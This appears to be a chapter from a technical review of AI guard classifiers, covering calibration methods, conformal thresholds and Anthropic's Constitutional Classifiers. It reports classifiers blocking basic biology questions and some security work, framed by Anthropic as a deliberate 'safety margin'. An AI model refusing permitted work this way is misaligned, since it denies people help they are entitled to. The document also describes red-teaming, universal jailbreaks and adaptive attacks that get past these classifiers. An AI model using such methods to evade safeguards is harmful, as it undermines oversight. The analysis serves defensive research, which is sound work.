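Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing both logits by a temperature T. With logits of 5 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", the probability of "unsafe" is 95% at T = 1, 82% at T = 2 and 73% at T = 3. To choose T, an operator collects labelled examples, tries many values of T, and keeps the one that minimizes the sum of −log p(correct label) over the examples. Confident errors add heavily to that sum, so an overconfident model gets a T above 1.

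Dividing the logits by T doesn't change which one is larger or the order of the scores, so the verdicts and the trade-off between recall and false positives stay the same. It therefore doesn't improve a gate that only compares one score with a threshold. The correction helps when an operator reads the score as a probability, for instance to decide when a person should review a case.

Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature T on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets. They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled examples. The table gives average expected calibration error (ECE) in percent.

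| Guard model | Prompts, original | Prompts, temperature | Prompts, contextual | Responses, original | Responses, temperature | Responses, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |

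A temperature fitted on XSTest hardly improved calibration on other prompts, and fitting it on examples from the same source as the test prompts helped more. On WildGuard's test prompts, Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error of 20.5%. This fell to 20.4% with the XSTest temperature and to 16.4% with one fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data.

Hu's results look far better because the test was easier. Hu pooled seven datasets, fitted a temperature on a random half of the items and tested it on the other half. The ECE of six general language models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, with temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Since both halves came from the same datasets, these results are roughly the best an operator could hope for after labelling a sample of current traffic. Temperature scaling doesn't change the verdicts, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the harmless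 texts.

### Contextual calibration

A guard model may lean towards one label whatever the input, and contextual calibration is meant to correct this. The operator gives the model an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probability of each of the two labels. For each real prompt, the operator divides each label's probability by the one recorded for that label, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

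When the prompt is just a space, Llama Guard 3 gives "safe" a probability of 90.5% and "unsafe" 9.5%. Suppose it gives a real prompt 80% and 20%. Dividing these by the probabilities for the space yields 0.88 and 2.11. After rescaling, the probability of "unsafe" is 70%, so the verdict changes from "safe" to "unsafe". This method in effect lowers the threshold for "unsafe" from 50% to 9.5%. It requires access to the model's instructions and probabilities but no data.

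Liu and colleagues call the method impressively effective for prompts. It lowered average ECE on prompts for five of their six models, but by only 0.2 to 2.9 points, and it made WildGuard's much worse. The premise is also questionable, because the method treats any preference for one label on an empty input as bias. An empty message is safe, so WildGuard's 99.5% probability for "safe" is a good answer. Correcting for it lowers WildGuard's threshold for flagging a prompt to a 0.5% probability of harm, so the model flags far more prompts. Its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's plain requests, which are all harmful, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, where 31% of prompts are harmful.

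Llama Guard 3 shows the same pattern. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose on OpenAI's data and ToxicChat, which have the smallest shares of harmful prompts, and fell on the other five prompt datasets. Harmful prompts make up a much smaller share of real traffic, so the method would probably worsen calibration there.

### Why newer measurements disagree

These are average ECEs from three studies, in percent. LLaDA-Guard is the guard model that *Safety Reconstructed* introduces.

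| Guard model | Liu and colleagues (prompts) | Hu | *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | not tested | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | not tested | not tested | 13.8 |
| LLaDA-Guard | not tested | not tested | 8.8 |

Some of the disagreement comes from using different datasets, but results differ even on the same one. On OpenAI's moderation data, Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 13.9% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 7.1% in *Safety Reconstructed*. For the smallest Qwen3Guard, *Safety Reconstructed* reports 28.8% and *UniGuard* reports 4.5%. The 28.8% figure comes from Qwen3Guard's strict mode, and the much higher F1 in *UniGuard* suggests that paper treated "controversial" prompts differently. If so, the same model can look well or badly calibrated depending on whose policy the labels follow,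 and a company that changes its policy would have to measure calibration again.

Hu's study compares guard models with prompted judges on the same texts. The four guard models had expected calibration errors between 7.6% and 17.8%, while the six judges averaged 20.5%. Two of the guard models were trained on data that overlaps with the test data. Without those cases, the guard models averaged about 13%, which is still better than the judges.

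Hu also tested how well low confidence predicts mistakes. If people review the least confident half of the verdicts, the error rate on the other half should be lower than the overall rate. For Gemma-2-9B it fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo-2-7B it fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, although OLMo's ECE was lower (12.7% against 16.8%). Confidence that the models stated on a scale from 1 to 10 had a lower ECE than the token probabilities for every model, but it was worse at separating mistakes from correct verdicts. Operators who use confidence to choose which verdicts to review should test how well it predicts mistakes and not rely on ECE.

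### When harmful prompts are rare

Most test sets contain far more harmful prompts than real traffic, so a probability that is correct on a test set is wrong on real traffic. LLaDA-Guard hides some of a prompt's words and measures how well it can restore them when the text is labeled unsafe and when it is labeled safe. It then converts the difference into a probability with Bayes' rule, on the explicit assumption that half of all prompts are unsafe.

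An operator can correct a calibrated score for a different base rate. Let q be the score, π₀ the share of harmful prompts where the score is calibrated and π the share in real traffic. The corrected odds that a prompt is harmful are

[q / (1 − q)] × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

If a guard model is calibrated on data where half the prompts are harmful, a score of 0.9 means a 90% probability of harm in that data. In traffic where one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, the same score means a probability of about 0.09%, or one in 1,100, provided that only the proportion of harmful prompts has changed. The score's odds of 9 are multiplied by the odds of harm in the traffic, 1/9,999, and divided by the odds in the calibration data, 1, which gives odds of about 0.0009.

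The cause, as with low precision, is that harmful prompts are rare in this traffic. If the model is calibrated on the balanced data, a score of 0.9 is nine times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones, but this traffic has 9,999 harmless prompts for every harmful one.

For the corrected probability to reach 90%, the original score would have to be about 0.99999. Guard models do produce scores that high. To be accurate, such a score has to be 90,000 times as common among harmful prompts as among harmless ones, and a test set with a few thousand harmless prompts can't confirm that. The correction also assumes that only the proportion of harmful prompts has changed. If real users write harmless prompts that look more suspicious than those in the test set, even 0.09% is too high.

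ECE can also hide confident misses when attacks are rare. Biswas tested Prompt Guard 2 on 778 harmless documents and 60 that contained hidden scams or misinformation. Its ECE was 6.2% overall and 90.7% on the attacks alone. The overall figure stayed low because only 7% of the documents were attacks. If attacks made up one in 10,000, a detector could miss every one with complete confidence and add at most 0.01 percentage points to its ECE. Across five datasets and three detectors, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average confidence that a missed attack was safe was always between 99% and 100%.

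Strictly, though, error on attacks alone does not measure calibration. If one in 10,000 ordinary-looking emails hides an attack, a calibrated detector should give each of them a 0.01% probability of being an attack, including the one that is. Biswas's measurements still show that sending low-confidence verdicts to a second check would have caught almost none of these misses.

### Training for calibration

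*UniGuard* builds calibration into training instead of correcting scores afterwards. It starts with 1,000 cases from public safety datasets. A language model rewrites each case as a conversation, a record of one AI agent using tools, and a record of several agents working together. These versions and the original prompts and responses make up about 8,500 examples for fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The training has three goals, including labeling each example correctly and giving versions of the same case similar internal representations and different cases dissimilar ones.

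The remaining goal is that a model which gets a case right in only some formats should be less sure of it in all of them. Let c be the model's confidence on one version of a case, and r the average probability it gives the correct label on the other versions. Training penalizes the square of the amount by which c and r differ beyond a margin of 0.05, with a weight of 0.2 when c is higher and 0.1 when it is lower. Suppose the model has 98% confidence on an agent record but gives the correct label an average probability of only 70% on the other versions. The penalty is then 0.2 × (0.98 − 0.70 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.011.

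The tests were ATBench (long agent records), PolicyGuardBench (agent records paired with written policies) and DynaBench. Each cell gives F1, then ECE, in percent.

| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, before training | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| UniGuard without the confidence goal | 66.0 / 26.4 | 66.8 / 38.1 | 74.8 / 25.4 |
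| UniGuard | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 60.5 / 22.0 | 59.3 / 45.7 | 75.5 / 19.4 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 7.1 / 45.0 | 87.6 / 15.2 | 72.0 / 8.2 |

The confidence goal cut average expected calibration error (ECE) from about 30% to 7.9% and left F1 nearly unchanged. Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out cases from the training collection, reduced ECE only to 18.5%, and contextual calibration reduced it to 15.3%. Thermometer, which trains a second model to predict a suitable temperature, came closest to the confidence goal's result, at about 10.3%.

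An F1 of 65 or 66 means many errors, and GPT-5.2 reached 81.8 on PolicyGuardBench. The formats were only partly new to UniGuard because it had trained on synthetic agent records. *UniGuard* makes no claim about new kinds of harm or new tools.

The paper also tests whether the guard model's confidence helps decide which verdicts to accept without review. It sets a confidence threshold that accepts at least 80% of verdicts on held-out training cases, then applies the same threshold to the three tests.

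| Test | Accepted, without the confidence goal | F1 on accepted | Accepted, with the confidence goal | F1 on accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 87.5 | 73% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 79.9 | 78% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 85.4 | 76% | 82.3 |

With the confidence goal, the share of verdicts accepted stayed close to what the operator planned, so the number of cases for review would be predictable. But the accepted verdicts were less accurate, partly because there were more of them. On PolicyGuardBench, F1 was 67.2 on accepted verdicts and 64.8 on all verdicts, so confidence hardly distinguished right from wrong there, even with an ECE of 10%. The paper doesn't report a fair comparison, in which both models accept the same share of verdicts.

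### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods avoid the need for calibrated scores. They use only the rank of a new score among scores from known cases, and the guarantee holds however poor the scores are. To limit false alarms, an operator scores n harmless prompts and computes for each new prompt

p = (1 + number of the n scores that are at least as high) / (n + 1).

The gate fires if p is at most α. With 999 harmless prompts and α = 1%, it fires when no more than nine of them score at least as high as the new prompt. If the new prompt is harmless and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten, so the false positive rate is at most 1%.

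The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new prompts is equally likely. It fails if new prompts tend to score higher than old ones. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a guarantee of 1 − α weakens to 1 − α − ρ if the total variation distance between the old and new data is at most ρ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If a fifth of the new traffic is of a kind that the calibration prompts lack, ρ is at least 0.2, and the guaranteed limit on the false positive rate rises from 1% to at least 21%.

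A detector's false alarm rate can rise well above its target when the prompts change. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) used a ranking rule to set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 instructions from Dolly, then applied them to real users' prompts in ToxicChat. One of their detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmless and malicious examples. Its false alarm rate on the real prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but some detectors then caught few jailbreaks of certain types, despite a high AUC on those types.

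Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it may not hold for subgroups, so the permitted false alarms could still all affect biologists.

*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) summarizes extensions of the method to several kinds of shift. When the inputs change, an operator can give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new traffic, but this can't help with kinds of prompt missing from the calibration set. When only the base rate changes, reweighting with unlabelled new data can restore the guarantee. For data that keep changing, adaptive methods move the threshold after each observed error, but a gate's operator seldom learns of misses, though reviewing flags can reveal false alarms.

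A recall guarantee calibrated on known attacks does not cover a new attack method. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a prompt's mismatch with known methods as a warning signal. They compute a p-value for each incoming attack prompt against every known attack method, based on distances between activations. If the last ten prompts fit none of the known methods, and this holds for three prompts in a row, the system raises an alarm and sends every later prompt to a stricter check. It detected 45.8% of unseen methods, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either version to MTK or Prompt Guard 2 increased the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were stopped by 7 to 10 percentage points. The tests used streams containing only attacks, but an attacker on a public service can mix in harmless prompts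 or spread the attacks over many accounts.

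## Constitutional Classifiers under deliberate attack

When ordinary users' prompts change, the operator mainly needs to know how much the gate's error rate rises. That rate matters much less against an attacker, who needs to find only one prompt that gets past the gate and still gets a useful answer. A gate that misses one harmful prompt in a million has a recall of 99.9999%, but whoever finds that prompt can send it every day and post it on a forum.

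An adaptive attacker also changes the attack in response to what the defense does. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can also provoke false alarms in four guard models that check images and text.

A large enough search will probably find some prompt that gets past a classifier, so developers try to measure how much work the search takes. They do this by red-teaming, which means inviting people to attack the system, often for money. Anthropic has published detailed red-teaming results for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

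### Training data written from rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The "constitution" is a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic then removes accidental refusals, translates and rewords the examples, and adds new attacks that a model generated from descriptions of known ones. Finally, it fine-tunes language models on these examples and a pool of ordinary harmless text.

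This method addresses two weaknesses of the detectors in earlier sections. Fomin's probes depended on which public datasets were in their training data, whereas a constitution lets developers generate examples for every category they can think of. The permitted list supplies harmless text on nearby subjects, like the matched examples that reduced false alarms for Kale and Vishwanath. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewriting generally raised recall at a fixed false positive rate. Larger input classifiers also lost less recall on kinds of rewriting absent from the training data. After a rule change, developers still have to retrain the classifiers, but they can generate the new data instead of collecting it by hand.

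The first version has two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads only the answer and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the system stops the answer there. Since the system can't take back a decision to stop, the training gradually moves from the estimate at each token to the highest estimate so far:

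p = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_s) over all s ≤ t,

where z_t is the raw score at token t, σ converts it to a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. Starting with the highest estimate would make training unstable, because only one token per answer would then influence the classifier. Stopping partway through can still be too late. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the user would have received harmful text before the stop in 1.17% of cases.

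### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

For the first red-teaming program, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants. About 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked at least three of their prompts. Each participant received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks are the main concern because making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training would need reliable help with most of them.

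A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model typically gives. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Participants submitted 113 reports in an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's full level of detail, no report passed on more than five.

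However, this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is too much for a public product. The result shows that a classifier can withstand many attackers if its operator accepts a very high rate of false alarms.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on an expanded list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. These classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of generated jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The test included 5,681 attempts built with methods that had not been used to rewrite the training data. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. They added 23.7% to computing costs. Three judges made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped fewer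 attacks, refused more real conversations and cost more.

This second test has a weakness the first did not, because its prompts were fixed in advance and nobody could adjust them after a refusal. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, which may make the 4.4% slightly optimistic.

### One universal jailbreak in a week

From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to get a Claude model guarded by Constitutional Classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a jailbreak Anthropic judged universal and another with one it called borderline universal.

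The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal operation it could investigate users who kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers.

A successful jailbreak may also yield worse answers. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's protections against weapons misuse are adequate, passing answers contained fewer of the expected details than an unguarded model's answers on seven of the eight questions. This was partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

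### Judging the answer together with the prompt

Further testing revealed two classes of attack that worked because one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the answer. In the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. This helps with unfamiliar attacks because, when the evidence of harm lies in the relation between two texts, no amount of training will let a classifier find it in one of them. The change needed no new training data, since they used their ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, for the new task.

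The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the next version added a cheaper classifier in front. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the first and second stages and f the share of traffic that the first passes on. The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + f · c₂.

The first stage used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses c₂ per request, the average total is 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂, with more than three quarters used by the first stage. The final version's first stage is an activation probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic. This reduces the total to about 0.055c₂, an eighth of the previous amount.

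Staging lowers recall because an attack that the first stage lets through never reaches the second. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 94%. Improving the second stage can't raise this above 99%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold and must detect unfamiliar attacks about as well as the rest of the system does.

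### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

The probes that Wang and colleagues tested relied heavily on phrasing. The first-stage probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ may be less prone to this because, unlike theirs, it reads all layers of the model, scores every token, and learns from a far larger and more varied set of examples.

Its training also deals with a problem peculiar to unfinished answers. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, but the training label covers the whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw scores over 16 tokens, and then weight the error at each position by

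w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s),

where z̄_t is the averaged score at position t and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. Suppose the averaged scores at three positions in a harmful answer are −4, −3 and 5. The last position gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so training hardly penalizes the probe for calling the beginning harmless. In a harmless answer, a high score gets the same large weight and a heavy penalty. The averaging prevents one odd token from stopping an answer. If one token scores 5 and the 15 around it score −4, the average is about −3.4, which corresponds to a 3% probability of harm.

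The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. This, like leaving out a whole dataset, is stricter than a random split. At a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe, slightly more than against a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than Haiku did.

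Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers, so one more often caught what the other missed. When the probe sends an exchange to the text classifier, the final system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the text classifier's. Anthropic argues in its summary that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. The lower correlation supports using both activations and text, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's claim. Testing that would require attacks aimed specifically at the probe.

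### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by the number of high-risk jailbreaks that red-teamers found in each. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if, for more than five of eight questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Attempts per jailbreak | Production refusals | Relative cost |
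|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic puts it at roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

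Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was a statistically uncertain increase in refusals measured on a different set of classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final system also refuses somewhat more than the two before it. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything.

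The robustness figures are based on very few jailbreaks. If the first and last systems were equally easy to break, there would still be a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 jailbreaks found in the two systems would be in the last, given its share of the attempts. Pooling the three systems that read prompt and answer together gives stronger evidence for that approach. They had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in their favor about 5% of the time. This calculation still assumes that the attempts were independent and the programs were alike, but Anthropic changed four of the eight questions and raised the rewards between programs, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

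### What hours of red-teaming can establish

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search only limits how easily similar people, with similar tools and rewards, could find one. Suppose attackers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, as in the public challenge. The chance of finding none in h hours is then e^(−h/3700), which is 28% for the 4,720 hours spent on the prototype. Finding none in the prototype and one in the public challenge is therefore weak evidence that the prototype was stronger.

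Red-teamers also found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of work on the final system. They had found four in the oldest of the four systems. At the same rate per attempt, they would have found an average of 1.1 in the 198,000 attempts on the final system, with a 32% chance of finding none.

Hours from different people are also not interchangeable. The four participants who passed every level of the public challenge needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. The 339 participants spent 3,700 hours in total, or about 11 hours each, so most of them probably stopped long before the point at which anyone succeeded. A thousand people working for three hours each might find none of the attacks that one expert could find in a week.

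Cunningham and colleagues, for example, report in their abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference that no attack on the third system in the table obtained detailed answers to all eight questions in more than 560,000 queries. But they add in a footnote to the full paper that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also found universal jailbreaks for deployed Constitutional Classifiers and for the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

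The tested system may also differ from the deployed one. In its safeguards report, Anthropic warns that its deployed classifiers might be less robust than those in the public challenge because they were smaller and had a lower target rate of false alarms. In the first program, the number of successful answers also ranged from four for the hardest question to more than 30 for the easiest, so a real attacker who needs answers to easier questions would face a weaker defense than the test suggests.

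Red-teaming can also expose faults outside the classifier. One apparent universal jailbreak in the first program came from a software error that let an answer continue briefly after the classifier had flagged it. But a test can't reveal a weakness in traffic that bypasses the classifier. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports such a gap that lasted eleven months. Anthropic also relies on classifiers for its later model Claude Fable 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*), so these limits apply to products in current use.

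### Retraining after an attack

Anthropic doesn't expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. In 2025 it predicted that highly effective, publicly known ones would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, because it would find them quickly and retrain. To test this plan, it split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date and had language models write variations on the earlier half. Training a classifier on these variations reduced the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

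The later attackers were still working against the old classifier, so the test shows that retraining covers many attacks the old classifier would soon have faced, but not how long attackers would need to defeat the new one. Retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. If Anthropic retrained the classifier this way many times without adding harmless biology to the training data, it could become steadily less useful to biologists.

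### Ten months of changing jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from February to December 2023. Its dataset has 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless prompts from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 were simulated using a website where users voted for jailbreaks. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks from the site, favoring those with many votes or rapidly growing vote counts, and paired each with a harmful question.

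Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on human-labelled prompts from the first month and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They also tried retraining every week. The current classifier labelled the new prompts, and they added these to the training data as if the labels were correct, then trained a new classifier on all the data so far. For comparison, they did the same with true labels.

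| Training | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the classifier's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, retraining reduced misses from 4.2% to 0.3% without further human labels. By the last month, the unchanged classifier's recall had fallen to 94.5%, while the self-trained classifier's recall was still 99.7%.

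The loop works when each new jailbreak resembles earlier ones. Suppose 100 prompts of a new type arrive in one week and the classifier catches 90 of them. The next training set has 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and the new classifier will probably learn to catch the rest. If the original classifier catches only 10, 90 attacks are labeled harmless in the training set, and the next classifier may be even more likely to let such attacks through.

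The dataset makes the first outcome more likely. Its 3,000 simulated jailbreaks come from only 76 different templates, so the classifier processed many of them repeatedly. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. Their results therefore concern changes in what is popular among users, which are slower and less directed than those an adaptive attacker makes.

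### A classifier that learns from its own mistakes

Self-training became much less reliable when the first classifier was weaker. With one week of human labels, recall at 0.3% false positives was 95.5% without retraining and 97.3% with weekly self-training. Monthly self-training gave 95.6%, and retraining every two months gave no benefit. With true labels, recall stayed at 99.6% or higher on every schedule. At 1% false positives, even weekly self-training from one week of labels lowered recall, from 98.0% to 97.5%.

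Retraining only on the prompts classified with the least confidence, to save computation, didn't work well either. Using the most uncertain half of the data reduced recall at 1% false positives from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the classifier that was never retrained. Low confidence is a poor guide to missed attacks, as Biswas also found for prompt injection detectors.

Piet and colleagues then tried two automated attack methods that were not in the dataset. The self-trained classifier caught 9% of the prompts from one and 12% from the other. If these attacks had arrived in live traffic, it would have labelled about nine in ten of them harmless, and the next classifier would have been trained on those labels.

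For such cases, they propose a slower check that doesn't depend on the classifier's labels. If a model gives a harmful answer, the check tests whether the suspected jailbreak also produces harmful answers to ten other forbidden questions. It caught 40% and 59% of the prompts from the two new methods. Across the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, with 1% false positives. Because the check needs a harmful answer, it can't prevent a jailbreak's first success, but it can provide examples for people to label before the next round of training.

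The rarity of attacks creates a further difficulty that does not show up in the dataset, where about one prompt in six is a jailbreak. If only 100 requests in a million were attacks, even a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean that more than nine in ten of the "jailbreaks" in the next training set were harmless requests, and the classifier would learn to repeat its own errors. An operator could feasibly have people check the roughly 1,100 flagged prompts, but they would still not see the attacks that the classifier had missed.

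The loop also assumes that the correct label for a prompt never changes. If the policy changed, each new classifier would still be trained on outdated labels from the previous one, so weekly retraining would preserve the old policy until someone supplied new labels.

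## Claude Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity classifiers in public use

In June 2026, Anthropic applied the design of its Constitutional Classifiers to much broader subjects than weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one new model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 went to the general public, with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When one of these classifiers fires, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

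According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps, and the user gets a notice. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal and a stated reason, unless they have opted in to the fallback.

### A launch with almost all biology blocked

Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, the company decided to divert most requests about biology and chemistry, partly because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and partly because models had become better at real scientific work. For example, Mythos 5 had outperformed specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

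Fable 5's classifiers blocked basic biology questions. Fable 5 answered none of the questions that the news site The Verge asked about cell membranes, mitochondria, hay fever, asthma drugs and mRNA vaccines, according to iFeng's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026). It sometimes answered "What is DNA?" and "What is cancer?". Opus 4.8 answered nearly everything that Fable 5 would not. Fable 5 answered chemistry questions more readily, and briefly described the explosive TNT but did not explain how to make it.

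Whether these blocks were errors depends on the policy. If it covers most of biology, the classifier was right to flag the question about mitochondria, and the occasional answer about DNA was a miss. Under a policy that covers only help with weapons, nearly all of these flags were false positives. Anthropic later called them false positives, although it had intended to block most of biology. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for its research and labs teams, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

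Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The rate for any one group of users could be very different. If 3% of sessions were about biology, the classifiers could divert all of them and the overall rate could still be below 5%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its own tests, mostly on science questions.

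Early reports about cybersecurity differed. A researcher at SANS, a security training organization, found that Opus 4.8 was answering requests about incident response and basic forensics. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a blog post by the software company Box, relays this complaint and adds that the classifier cannot tell that a user is a defender. But Endor Labs, a security company, had no refusals on 200 security-related coding tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of such work, the true refusal rate would very probably be below 1.5%. Both reports can be right, because fixing code and investigating a break-in lead to very different prompts.

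The cybersecurity classifiers had high recall on undisguised attacks. In ExploitBench, a test in which a model builds exploits for known browser bugs, they flagged 407 of 410 runs. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model could do some of the work before then.

### Why the boundary lies in harmless territory

Anthropic calls its deliberate over-blocking a safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request must look very clearly safe to get past the classifiers, and the margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

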